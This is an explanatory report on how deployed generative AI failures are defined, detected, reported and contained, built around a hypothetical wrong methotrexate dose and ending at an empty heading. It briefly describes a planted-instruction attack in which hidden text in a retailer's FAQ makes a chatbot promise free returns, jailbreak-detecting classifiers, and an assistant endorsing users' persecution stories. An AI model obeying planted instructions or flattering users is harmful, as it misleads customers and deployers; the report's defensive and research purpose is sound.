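# Responding to and reporting failures of deployed generative AI, with the evidence from healthcare

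## What counts as a failure of a deployed generative AI system?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or actions in response to an input. It runs on a generative model, a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training on examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. Models that produce text are called large language models, and ChatGPT is the best-known product built on them. Systems that also take actions, such as sending email or changing a record, are usually called agents.

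A model normally reaches the people it affects through two kinds of organisation. The provider develops the model, or a product based on it, and puts it on the market. The deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, uses that product in its own work. A system is deployed when it leaves testing and starts to serve real users. The terms vary a little between sources. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the rulebook for a public catalogue of harmful events, uses "developer" instead of "provider" and counts individual users and even attackers as deployers.

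In a hypothetical case, a clinic gives its doctors a chatbot that drafts prescriptions. The company that sells the chatbot is the provider, and the clinic is the deployer. A doctor asks for a starting dose of methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients take once a week, and the chatbot drafts 10 mg once a day. A patient who followed that draft would take seven times the intended weekly dose, which can be fatal.

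### How these failures differ from ordinary software faults

When a conventional dose calculator breaks, it usually freezes, shows an error message, or returns the same wrong number for the same inputs. An engineer can reproduce the fault, find the instruction that caused it, correct it and test the correction. Much of this process doesn't work for the chatbot.

A generative AI system can fail while running normally and responding promptly. A draft with the wrong dose can have the same layout, fluent wording and confident tone as a correct one, so the doctor must know the correct dose or look it up to notice the error. Such an error is usually called a hallucination, meaning output that states something false or unsupported as if it were fact. An omission, where the output leaves out something that matters, can be harder still to spot because there is nothing on the page to check.

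The same question can also get different answers. A large language model generates text one fragment at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software commonly picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "week" has a probability of 98 per cent and "day" has 2 per cent, about one draft in fifty is dangerous. A tester who asks the question ten times has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no error (0.98 multiplied by itself ten times). The software-security group OWASP, quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), gives this "stochastic generation" as one reason why responding to AI incidents differs from established cybersecurity practice.

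Scale also matters, because a model that is wrong about methotrexate can endanger patients at every clinic that bought it, while a doctor who makes the same mistake endangers only their own patients. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "multiplicity". Popular chatbots have millions of monthly users, so even a small probability of hallucination can affect thousands of people.

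Finally, engineers often have no single line of code to fix. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and engineers can seldom identify the ones behind a particular answer. The answer also depends on instructions added by the provider and the clinic, any documents the system retrieves, and what the user typed earlier. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) explains that tracing a cause is hard because behaviour is tied to the setting of use and things can go wrong at many points in a system's life, including during the response to an earlier incident. Providers therefore tend to make indirect repairs, such as retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or adding a filter, and any of these can change the answers to other questions.

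Conventional programs also have intermittent faults and silent errors, and a bad update can reach millions of machines overnight. Generative models are unusual because these traits occur together, and while every technical indicator shows normal operation.

### Two definitions of an incident

A failure is something a system does, while an incident is an event in the world that involves harm or the danger of it. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot can give a wrong answer that nobody reads, and a fraudster can do great harm with a voice-cloning tool that works as designed. Intended harms like the fraudster's influenced the choice of the word "incident". McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, recalls that "accident", "failure" and "malfunction" left out such harms, while "hazard" and "vulnerability" did not describe events.

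The most influential official definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. For Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm must fall under one of four heads:

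- injury to people's health, psychological harm included
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD uses the term "hazard" when harm is plausible but has not happened. An incident is serious if it causes death or serious damage to health.

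The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, uses a shorter definition. Its editors look for an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system "is implicated". Atherton and McGregor state that the database does not adjudicate every factual claim, so an entry records what public sources report. In the heading of one entry from September 2026, for example, an AI scribe (a tool that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note) "reportedly" added a false claim of psychedelic-mushroom use to an Australian patient's record.

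The two definitions differ most clearly on near misses, failures that could have caused harm but that somebody caught, or that happened to hurt no one. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, which puts them outside the OECD's definition of an incident. The database's editors accept them as incidents only if something outside the system prevented the harm. It counts as near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard then prevented the harm. The database has a separate category, the "issue", for dangers not yet tied to any event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, explain that the review queue had a backlog of such submissions.

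The line between harm and a near miss is difficult to draw in practice. In one early round of labelling, annotators for the AI Incident Database marked 41 entries as harm caused and 15 as near misses, and could not decide on 44. Specialists have not agreed on where the line should be either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes both harm and near misses in its working definition, but notes that there was no consensus as of July 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists the boundary as unsolved, and observes that the EU AI Act's legal category of "serious incident" excludes near misses. Restricting the term to actual harm gives a firmer count but leaves out events that expose the same fault before anyone gets hurt.

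Both definitions treat causation broadly. The database's editors apply a "but-for" test, which a harm meets if it probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the main cause. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, written for the OECD, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) ask whoever files a report to say how the system was involved. Direct involvement means that the system caused the harm, contributed to it, or failed to act when it should have. Indirect involvement includes human error, misuse and overreliance. Their example of overreliance is a physician accepting a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool.

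That classification is debatable, because the tool's output was wrong but the label directs attention to the physician. The categories are not exclusive, so a careful reporter could also tick "direct cause", but two reporters could easily describe the same event differently. Paeth and colleagues point out that the but-for question may be impossible to answer, because it concerns a world that did not happen.

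### The wrong dose under each definition

The methotrexate draft can meet several fates, and its classification changes with each.

| What happens to the draft | Perset and Aranda (OECD) | Atherton and McGregor (AI Incident Database) |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find the error before release | Hazard | Issue, or out of scope |
| The doctor spots the error and deletes the draft | Hazard (near miss) | Usually no incident |
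| The chatbot's own dose check blocks the draft | Hazard (near miss) | Usually no incident |
| A pharmacist notices and refuses to dispense | Hazard (near miss) | Incident (near harm) |
| Nobody notices and the patient falls ill | Incident; serious if the illness is grave | Incident, once someone reports the link |

The definitions explicitly conflict on the pharmacist's catch, and the case is less simple than the table suggests. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and workflows. If the clinic has made a pharmacist responsible for checking every draft from the chatbot, then on a strict reading that pharmacist is a built-in safeguard working as designed, and the catch no longer counts as near harm. The same error, with the same danger, would count as near harm if a pharmacist in a shop down the road, who knows nothing of the chatbot, caught it,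 because that pharmacist is plainly an outside factor.

The uncaught error, the most harmful outcome in the table, can also leave the fewest records. Low blood counts are a known side effect of methotrexate, so the patient's doctors may treat the illness without asking where the dose came from. The OECD definition would still apply because the harm is real, but no one would know to apply it.

Evidence about such events comes in four grades. Harm is confirmed when an investigation, a court or the medical record links the illness to the chatbot's output. It is alleged when the patient or a lawsuit claims that link but nobody has established it. An error caught in use, like the one the pharmacist caught, shows that the fault reached practice but not that it injured anyone. An error found in tests shows only that the system can fail in that way.

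Many errors of the last sort come from red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. Red teaming covers the failures that testers think to look for, but Sidhu and colleagues stress that real use can produce others.

### One incident or a hundred?

If clinics across a country request 5,000 methotrexate drafts in a month and the same fault affects 2 per cent of them, the chatbot gets 100 wrong. In this example, pharmacists stop 97 of the faulty drafts, and the other three patients fall ill.

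Under the OECD definition, the three illnesses could count as three incidents or as one, because a "series of events" qualifies as a single incident. Perset and Aranda chose that phrase partly to allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one. The 97 near harms remain hazards. In the AI Incident Database, each illness could have its own record, and in principle so could each near harm. To keep such repetition manageable, the database's editors call a distinct incident a "variant" if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. They may still open a full record when grouping would hide distinct people, places or responses.

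So the number of incidents can be anywhere from one to a hundred, or zero. It would be zero if a researcher published the 2 per cent error rate without identifying any patient or prescription. Atherton and McGregor would have editors file that study as an issue, because it reports a pattern rather than a particular event.

The count also depends on how later developments are recorded. If one of the three patients sues a year later, the database's editors add the lawsuit to the existing record. The OECD's monitor groups news stories automatically, and according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an open problem. Until someone solves this, a total number of AI incidents means little unless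 the counting rule is given with it.

### Google's three-way split

Incident responders need to know what kind of problem they face and which team should handle it. A manager in Google's Trust and Safety team offered one way of sorting incidents in May 2026, at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency. In *Expect the unexpected*, Kumakaw separates three types.

Cybersecurity incidents concern a system's confidentiality (whether secrets stay secret), integrity (whether data stay correct) and availability (whether the service stays up). Examples include unauthorised access and malware, which can affect any product. AI incidents concern a model's output and logic. They can happen "on" AI, as when a chatbot hallucinates, or "via" AI, as when someone uses a model to generate misinformation. In AI-connected cyber incidents, AI enlarges a familiar threat, for instance by automating phishing,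 in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving up passwords.

The methotrexate draft is an AI incident of the "on" kind. Other cases, such as prompt injection, are harder to classify. Kumakaw lists prompt injection under the multiplier heading, although the attacker plants instructions in material that the AI system reads, which makes the system a target. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at the same workshop, divides incidents into two categories and puts prompt injection under "AI under attack". The other category, misuse or malfunction, includes hallucination and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

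Both schemes separate a bad answer from a security breach, which is necessary because older security definitions can miss harm caused by an authorised system. A NIST definition that Mayer Brown quotes describes a cybersecurity incident largely in terms of events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority". The clinic's chatbot is authorised, so a clinic that monitors it only for intruders would get no alert about the wrong dose. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal incident definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

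## How do organisations find out that a model has failed?

Alarms designed to detect intruders don't detect bad output, such as a wrong drug dose, so organisations have to check the text itself. Large providers do this in stages. Sidhu and colleagues describe automated filters that check each exchange as it happens, slower programs that re-examine whatever the filters flagged, and periodic reviews of stored logs. Failures that get past all of these come to light only if users, employees, outside researchers, journalists or the parties to a lawsuit notice them.

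### Screening in real time

The fastest check is a classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to belong to a category, such as instructions for making a weapon. Providers run classifiers on what the user types, what the model writes, or both, and can block an answer before anyone reads it.

Since the check runs on every exchange, it has to be fast and use little computing power. Some providers therefore use a cascade, in which a simple classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade that defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside the model as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's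 models, also studies two-stage cascades. It measures false alarms and misses separately for short prompts, long inputs and conversations of several turns, because good results on one kind of input may not carry over to another.

Both systems look for misuse, so they wouldn't help with the methotrexate draft, where an honest doctor asked an ordinary question. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, list three ways to detect invalid answers: ask the model to judge its own output, train a second model on examples labelled by people, or generate several answers and compare them. They consider none of these fully effective or cost-efficient.

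Comparing answers would work fairly well on the methotrexate draft, because the model writes "day" instead of "week" only 2 per cent of the time. In about 90 per cent of cases, five further drafts would all say "week", so the faulty draft would stand out. However, the clinic would pay for six drafts instead of one, and the method would miss any error that the model makes every time.

### Why most alerts are false

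Harmful conversations are rare, so even an accurate classifier is hard to use. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones each day.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 50,000 | about 50,100 |
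| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,949,900 | about 9,949,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 1 alert in 500 is correct. But in a laboratory test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, the same classifier would raise 955 alerts, and 950 of them would be correct. Developers can avoid being misled by such results if they measure on live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, reports refusal rates from the first week after deployment.

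At two minutes per alert, reviewing a day's alerts would take about 1,670 hours, which is full-time work for more than 200 people. The reviewers would see over 500 false alarms for every real case and might well start dismissing alerts too quickly, a problem Sidhu and colleagues warn of as "alert fatigue".

Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful conversations, the workload would hardly change, and only 1 alert in 500 would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05 per cent would help far more. It would leave about 5,000 false alarms, and roughly 1 alert in 54 would be real. *ConformalGuard* (2026) makes the same point with email. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent sends 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts, and a rate of 1.5 per cent sends 750, but a test with equal numbers of good and bad emails would not reveal the difference.

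Triage, the sorting of alerts by urgency, therefore has to be partly automatic. Suppose that a slower second check keeps 90 per cent of the real cases and dismisses 99 per cent of the false alarms. Reviewers would then receive about 585 alerts, of which about 85 (1 in 7) would be real. Three people could read them all in a day. The second check would miss nine or ten real cases, in addition to the five missed by the first. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, when both could easily flag a poisoning scene in someone's novel.

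The odds also limit what a provider can reasonably do with a first-stage alert. Automatically suspending every flagged account would lock out tens of thousands of innocent users a day. A sensible provider would suspend an account only after a person had confirmed the case, and would review first the alerts that could have the most serious consequences.

### Slower checks and log reviews

The slower checks can use more computation because no user is waiting for them, so they can assess a whole conversation instead of one message. But the user may already have the answer by the time a check finishes, and a check that examines only flagged conversations cannot catch the five that the classifier missed.

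Periodic log reviews can find problems that nobody had thought to screen for, because they can include conversations that no classifier flagged. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. To protect privacy, it used software that summarises groups of conversations. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, found in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In some worrying exchanges, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution. The study mostly measures potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

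Logs are more useful when they also record outcomes. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose MedLog, a standard record for each use of a medical AI system, and describe trying it in four deployments. One was in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, where a predictive model (not a generative one) warned staff of failing circulation or breathing. Clinicians complained of frequent alarms just after admission. The logs confirmed that 16.5 per cent of all alarms came within an hour of a patient's arrival, and the team stopped sending physicians alerts during the first hour after admission.

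The Bern logs also showed a fault that nobody could see at the bedside. The predicted risk fell as the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The team could find this only because it knew which patients had deteriorated, whereas the provider of a general chatbot rarely knows what happened to its users.

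### What users and staff notice

Users know what happened after the model answered, but many can't judge the answer itself, which is often why they asked. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. A provider that relied on ratings would count such conversations as successes.

Employees of the deployer can compare the output with the actual case, as the Bern clinicians did, and hospital staff have their own reporting systems. The provider's engineers know what changed in the model and when, so they may recognise a fault before anyone outside the company, but they may also fear for their jobs if they speak up. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that four (Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI) clearly described a way for employees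 to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. Other companies may have internal channels that their frameworks don't mention.

### Microsoft's incident records

The best figures on how often people notice failures that monitoring systems miss come from Microsoft. Chen and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of incidents in the company's generative AI cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024, and an equal number from its other cloud services.

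| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents reported by monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

"People" includes engineers and customers. Mitigating an incident means restoring the service, which may happen before anyone has fixed the cause. The paper omits the real durations because of company policy, but on these figures generative AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate (the paper's text gives 1.83 times). Chen and colleagues don't report how long the incidents took to detect.

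This is partly because the services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. One monitor in the paper raises an alert when more than 4 per cent of requests fail within an hour. A request that returns a wrong dose doesn't count as a failure, because the system has delivered an answer without a technical error.

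The 38.3 per cent figure covers incidents of all kinds, so it does not show what share of wrong answers monitors miss. Among the high-severity incidents they examined more closely, Chen and colleagues classed only 14.5 per cent as invalid output, which included faulty content filters. The rest were slow services and failed deployments. The 38.3 per cent figure also excludes failures that nobody noticed. For wrong answers alone, the share detected by people may well be higher, since users often report these, according to Chen and colleagues.

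A newer Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), found a larger role for monitors. It examined 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025, and automated alerts caught 74 per cent of them before customers complained. A quarter of the April incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and a quarter of the May incidents took more than about 49 hours. These times run from the start of the incident, so they include any delay in noticing it.

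The two studies used different samples, so the higher share of automatic detection doesn't prove that monitoring improved. It is also weak evidence about how bad answers are detected, because only about five of the 156 incidents were cases of invalid output. Companies' accounts of their own failures are better evidence of how long a wrong answer can go unnoticed.

### Reports from outside researchers

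Outside researchers can try things that a provider's own testers didn't, and can check whether several companies' models share a flaw. They usually can't see logs or other people's conversations. Their findings are of little use until they reach someone who can act on them.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Existing channels mostly come from software security, where a flaw is typically a way for an attacker to break in. Nine policies accept reports of unauthorised data access and none excludes them, whereas only one accepts reports of hallucinations and six exclude them.

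Some vendors excluded AI problems because the behaviour was expected or had no measurable effect on security, others because they couldn't reproduce it reliably. These are fair reasons not to pay a security reward, but the exclusions can leave a researcher who finds a model recommending a dangerous dose with nowhere obvious to report it. The exclusions also fit poorly with publicly recorded failures. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that most of the incidents concerned unsafe content.

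*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and public databases. It builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others, who had found that AI flaw reporting was not streamlined and that a report made for one organisation was hard for another to use. It also keeps that proposal's broad idea of a flaw, which covers unsafe or otherwise undesirable behaviour even when no attacker is involved and no one has been harmed.

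The comparison included four forms from three large providers, as they stood on the dates shown.

| Form | What it takes | Anonymous reports? | Required fields | Date viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Security vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 | July 2025 |
| Google AI vulnerability programme | Security vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 | January 2026 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Security vulnerabilities | No | 4 | September 2025 |
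| OpenAI "Report Content" | Content that breaks policy or expectations | No | 6–9 | January 2026 |

HackerOne and Bugcrowd handle flaw reports for other organisations. Sidhu and colleagues note that users can also email safety reports to Anthropic and that Microsoft's security portal accepts anonymous reports.

Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about developers' channels for reporting flaws, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Most forms asked only for the model's name, although developers said they also needed the version, the location and how the person had accessed the model. There was little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors, even when the same flaw probably affected them, so a researcher who wants to warn five companies may have to fill in five forms.

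FLARE-AI, a system built by Longpre and colleagues, replaces these with one form that has six required fields. The system can send a report to several developers, security bodies and databases at once. It directs people who report images of child sexual abuse to the proper authorities instead, because even possessing such evidence can be illegal. Several recipients have committed to joining. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether the system leads to more reports or quicker repairs.

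### Journalists and courts

An injured user may never look for a vendor's reporting form. Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers may be unable to detect some harms, especially diffuse ones, and that these come to light only when the people affected complain to the company, the police or the press. Journalists can connect complaints that seemed isolated, but they tend to pick striking stories and often work from a user's screenshots without access to the provider's logs.

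A court can order a company to hand over internal records, and can hear witnesses under oath. But someone first has to suspect the AI system and bring a case. Lawsuits can take years, and many end in settlements that keep the evidence private. A court also can't obtain logs that the company never kept or has lawfully deleted.

### The records needed to reconstruct a failure

Suppose the clinic learns of the wrong methotrexate dose a month later. Its engineers would probably get the right answer if they asked the chatbot again, so they need the original exchange and a record of everything that shaped it.

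| Record | What it could show in the methotrexate case |
|---|---|
| User's request and full output | What the doctor asked, and the exact draft |
| Model version and settings | Whether the error began with an update |
| System instructions | Whether the provider or the clinic had told the model to use daily doses |
| Retrieved documents | Whether a source gave the wrong dose or the model misread a correct one |
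| Tool calls | Whether the system looked up the dose or sent the prescription, and with what values |
| Approvals | Who authorised the latest change to the system, and who signed the prescription |

Records of agents need to be especially detailed because agents can take many steps between a request and its result. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent that normally checks a person's order history before giving advice. When limits on the number of requests block the lookup, it offers generic advice instead. Investigators could find the cause in a log of the failed tool call, but not in the final message. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep the agent's written reasoning, which public incident databases rarely contain. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that investigators need to know which tools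 an agent actually used, since it may have had access to many more.

These records are also a privacy risk. A complete log of the clinic's chatbot would contain patients' names, illnesses and drugs, and possibly anything else in the documents it retrieved. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting as little personal data as possible and replacing names with codes, but warn that attackers can sometimes still identify people. They accept that such limits can leave too little detail to trace a failure. In their own study, Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations because of privacy restrictions, so they couldn't follow a user whose beliefs changed over weeks of separate chats.

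MedLog proposes keeping compact records of routine use and fuller ones where the risk is higher. An organisation can store detailed traces for a random sample, for cases that trigger a warning, or for the period after a major update. Each option can miss failures. In the earlier example, a random 1 per cent sample would preserve, on average, one of the day's 100 harmful conversations. Keeping every flagged conversation would preserve 95 of them, but would also store about 50,000 harmless conversations.

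## What happens, step by step, once a failure is found?

A team that confirms a failure usually has to stop the harm before it knows the cause. This may happen at night, while customers are still using the system, so organisations try to plan their response in advance. Most of the structure of these plans for AI comes from cybersecurity.

### The response cycle

The usual starting point is SP 800-61, NIST's guidance on computer security incidents. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), describes how the work has changed since 2012. The earlier version showed a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Incidents were fairly rare then, and teams usually dealt with one in a day or two. Recovery now often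 takes weeks or months, and the new version replaces the phases with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Teams should often share lessons as soon as they learn them, without waiting for a final review.

For a generative AI system, the work comes down to seven steps, which often overlap:

1. In preparation, the organisation lists its AI systems, decides who may switch them off and keeps an older version ready.
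2. In triage, someone checks that the report is real and rates its severity.
3. Containment stops further harm, even if the cause is still unknown.
4. Investigation establishes what happened, to whom and why.
5. Repair removes the cause, for example by correcting a document that the model relies on.
6. Recovery brings the service back in stages, while staff watch it more closely than usual.
7. In the review, the team writes a post-mortem, an account of what happened, why, and what will change.

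Nelson and colleagues advise teams not to handle incidents in the order they arrive, so teams need a way to compare them. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), published by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, describes a severity scale from OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025). The scale rates five things from 1 (low) to 4 (critical): the effect on the AI's performance, on data, on availability, and on reputation and finances, and the effort needed for repair. The highest score becomes the overall rating, so low scores in other areas can't offset a severe effect in one.

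None of the five categories covers injury to a person. A clinic that used the scale to classify the wrong methotrexate dose would have to record a possible death as poor performance or a reputational problem, so it would do better to add a sixth category for injury.

### What the AI guides add

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, made an early proposal for frontier models, the most capable ones of the day. Their concern was catastrophe, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen, but much of their advice suits smaller failures too. They sort a provider's options into five classes:

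- restrict particular users
- limit how often people can use the model
- remove capabilities or features
- forbid certain uses
- shut the model down

A provider should decide beforehand what evidence will trigger these measures, who may order them and what customers will use in the meantime. Some triggers may need to be automatic because people would react too slowly. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest considering whether several people should have the power to order a halt, and give the example of Toyota, where any worker on the production line could stop it. These measures depend on the provider controlling access to the model. If it has released the model's files publicly, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

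The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), matches containment to the design of the system. A team would add filters to a plain chatbot, wipe the memory of one that remembers earlier conversations, disable an agent's tools, or quarantine suspect documents if the system searches a collection. CoSAI also says to copy the evidence first, since wiping a memory can destroy the proof of what went wrong. That is sensible when copying takes minutes, but a hospital should not leave a dangerous system running while a long copy finishes.

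The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) presents a framework called AI-IRS, which is based on observability and controllability. Observability is how well people can see what the system is doing and why, and controllability is how precisely they can intervene. Suppose an outdated document caused the wrong methotrexate dose. A clinic that can stop its chatbot but can't trace the document has to shut the whole system down. If it can trace the document but can't remove it, it can only observe the problem. If it can do both, it can remove that document and keep the rest of the system running.

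Tuscano and Pagna Disso propose GenAI-IRF, which combines six recurring types of incident with a structured playbook of actions prepared in advance. It addresses new incidents such as manipulated models, stolen data and cascades of misinformation. OWASP instead organises its guide by target, with separate sections for attacks on AI systems, supply chains and outside model providers. The guide is for security staff who know little about generative AI.

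CoSAI, OWASP and the Japanese institute all keep phases from the 2012 circle. The institute attributes them to the third revision, where Nelson and colleagues present them as the previous model, but this matters little in practice. A more serious limitation is that most of the guides are mainly about attacks. CoSAI suggests five questions for investigators, including whether anyone got past the system's safeguards and whether an attacker altered a prompt. For the methotrexate draft, investigators would answer yes only to the question about unexpected and potentially harmful content, and that doesn't help explain why an honest request produced a dangerous answer.

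### Ways to contain a failure

The table compares six common measures. The speeds are rough estimates for an organisation that has prepared the measure and has the authority to use it.

| Measure | Speed | Main side effects | Can the team undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system instructions | Minutes | Unpredictable changes to other answers | Yes, if it saved the old text |
| Add a filter | Minutes for a simple rule, days or more for a trained classifier | Blocks some good answers and misses reworded bad ones | Yes |
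| Switch off a tool or feature | Minutes | Users lose that function | Yes |
| Limit users or usage | Minutes | Shuts out honest users; the rest still get errors | Yes |
| Roll back to an older version | Minutes to hours | Old faults return and improvements disappear | Yes, by upgrading again |
| Withdraw the system | Minutes | Everyone loses the service, and products built on it may break | Yes, unless someone deletes the model |

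Changing the instructions takes only a sentence, but the model may ignore it in some conversations and apply it too broadly in others. A filter doesn't change how the model behaves, so its effects are easier to predict, but they can still be bad. If the clinic blocked every answer containing both "methotrexate" and "daily", it would also block the warning never to take methotrexate daily.

CoSAI also suggests lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. In the methotrexate example, the odds were 49 to 1 in favour of "week" over "day". Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares those odds to 2,401 to 1, so the wrong word would appear about once in 2,400 drafts instead of once in 50. However, lowering the temperature makes the error more likely when the wrong word already has the higher probability. If "day" had a probability of 60 per cent,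 halving the temperature would raise it to about 69 per cent.

For agents, switching off a tool is often the best first step because it stops the agent from acting through that tool but lets the conversation continue. Meghnagi and colleagues want teams to be able to cut an agent's access to a single connected service within minutes, without redeploying the whole application. Limiting usage is a weaker measure. A clinic that halves the number of drafts should expect half as many wrong doses, but each remaining draft is as risky as before.

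Rollback works only if the older version still exists, and it can't undo emails, payments or prescriptions that have already gone out. Full withdrawal is the surest way to stop new errors, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could itself cause deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. For a system that people rely on, O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on a fallback with customers in advance, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. A provider could also keep the service running only for a short list of safety-critical customers.

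Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each measure should last. Their examples are an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary one that lasts up to two weeks, and a permanent solution. Without a deadline, a crude filter added in a hurry can easily stay in place after the incident is over.

### Who does what

Kumakaw divides the work of managing a generative AI incident at Google into four tasks. Coordinating means assembling the response teams and keeping their efforts aligned. Communicating means running the main channels, keeping one live document that everyone treats as the true record, and notifying executives. Controlling means owning the response, setting its priorities and speeding it up where necessary. Connecting means understanding the problem well enough to spot gaps and check whether other products have it too.

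Several products often share one model, and a conventional team might neglect to connect a failure in one product with the others. The people repairing a shopping assistant, for example, may not realise that the same fault affects a medical chatbot.

Someone must also have the authority to switch the model off. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for that decision and AI engineers carry it out. Lawyers advise on it, and communications staff are told. Meghnagi and colleagues identify at least four natural owners of an AI incident: the security team, the AI platform team, the application's owner, and the privacy or legal office. Each may wait for another to act unless the organisation has settled their roles beforehand.

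A deployer has a further difficulty because the failure happens in its service, but its provider holds much of the evidence and controls many of the possible repairs. CoSAI makes the provider responsible for the model's basic robustness, standard safeguards and the machines that run it. The deployer is responsible for its own instructions, filters and monitoring, and for detecting incidents. A clinic can therefore find and block a wrong dose, but it can't inspect the training change that may have caused the error.

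The clinic may not be able to get the logs from the provider. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If a clinic learned of a wrong dose after five weeks, the provider's copy could already be gone, so the clinic would need its own.

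Contracts can settle some of this beforehand. Nelson and colleagues say contracts should clearly define the duties of the provider and the customer, and the response team should know what information the two will exchange and what the provider may do on the customer's behalf. The provider can also be the first to notice a problem, because it can compare events across many customers.

The Japanese institute uses an invented scenario to show what happens without such arrangements. An attacker hides an instruction in a retailer's list of frequently asked questions, and the retailer's chatbot starts telling customers that all returns are free. Return requests overwhelm the warehouse. The model's developer says the model was working normally, and the company that adapted it finds nothing unusual in its records. The retailer can't tell who is responsible and suspends its use of AI.

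### A false refund promise, hour by hour

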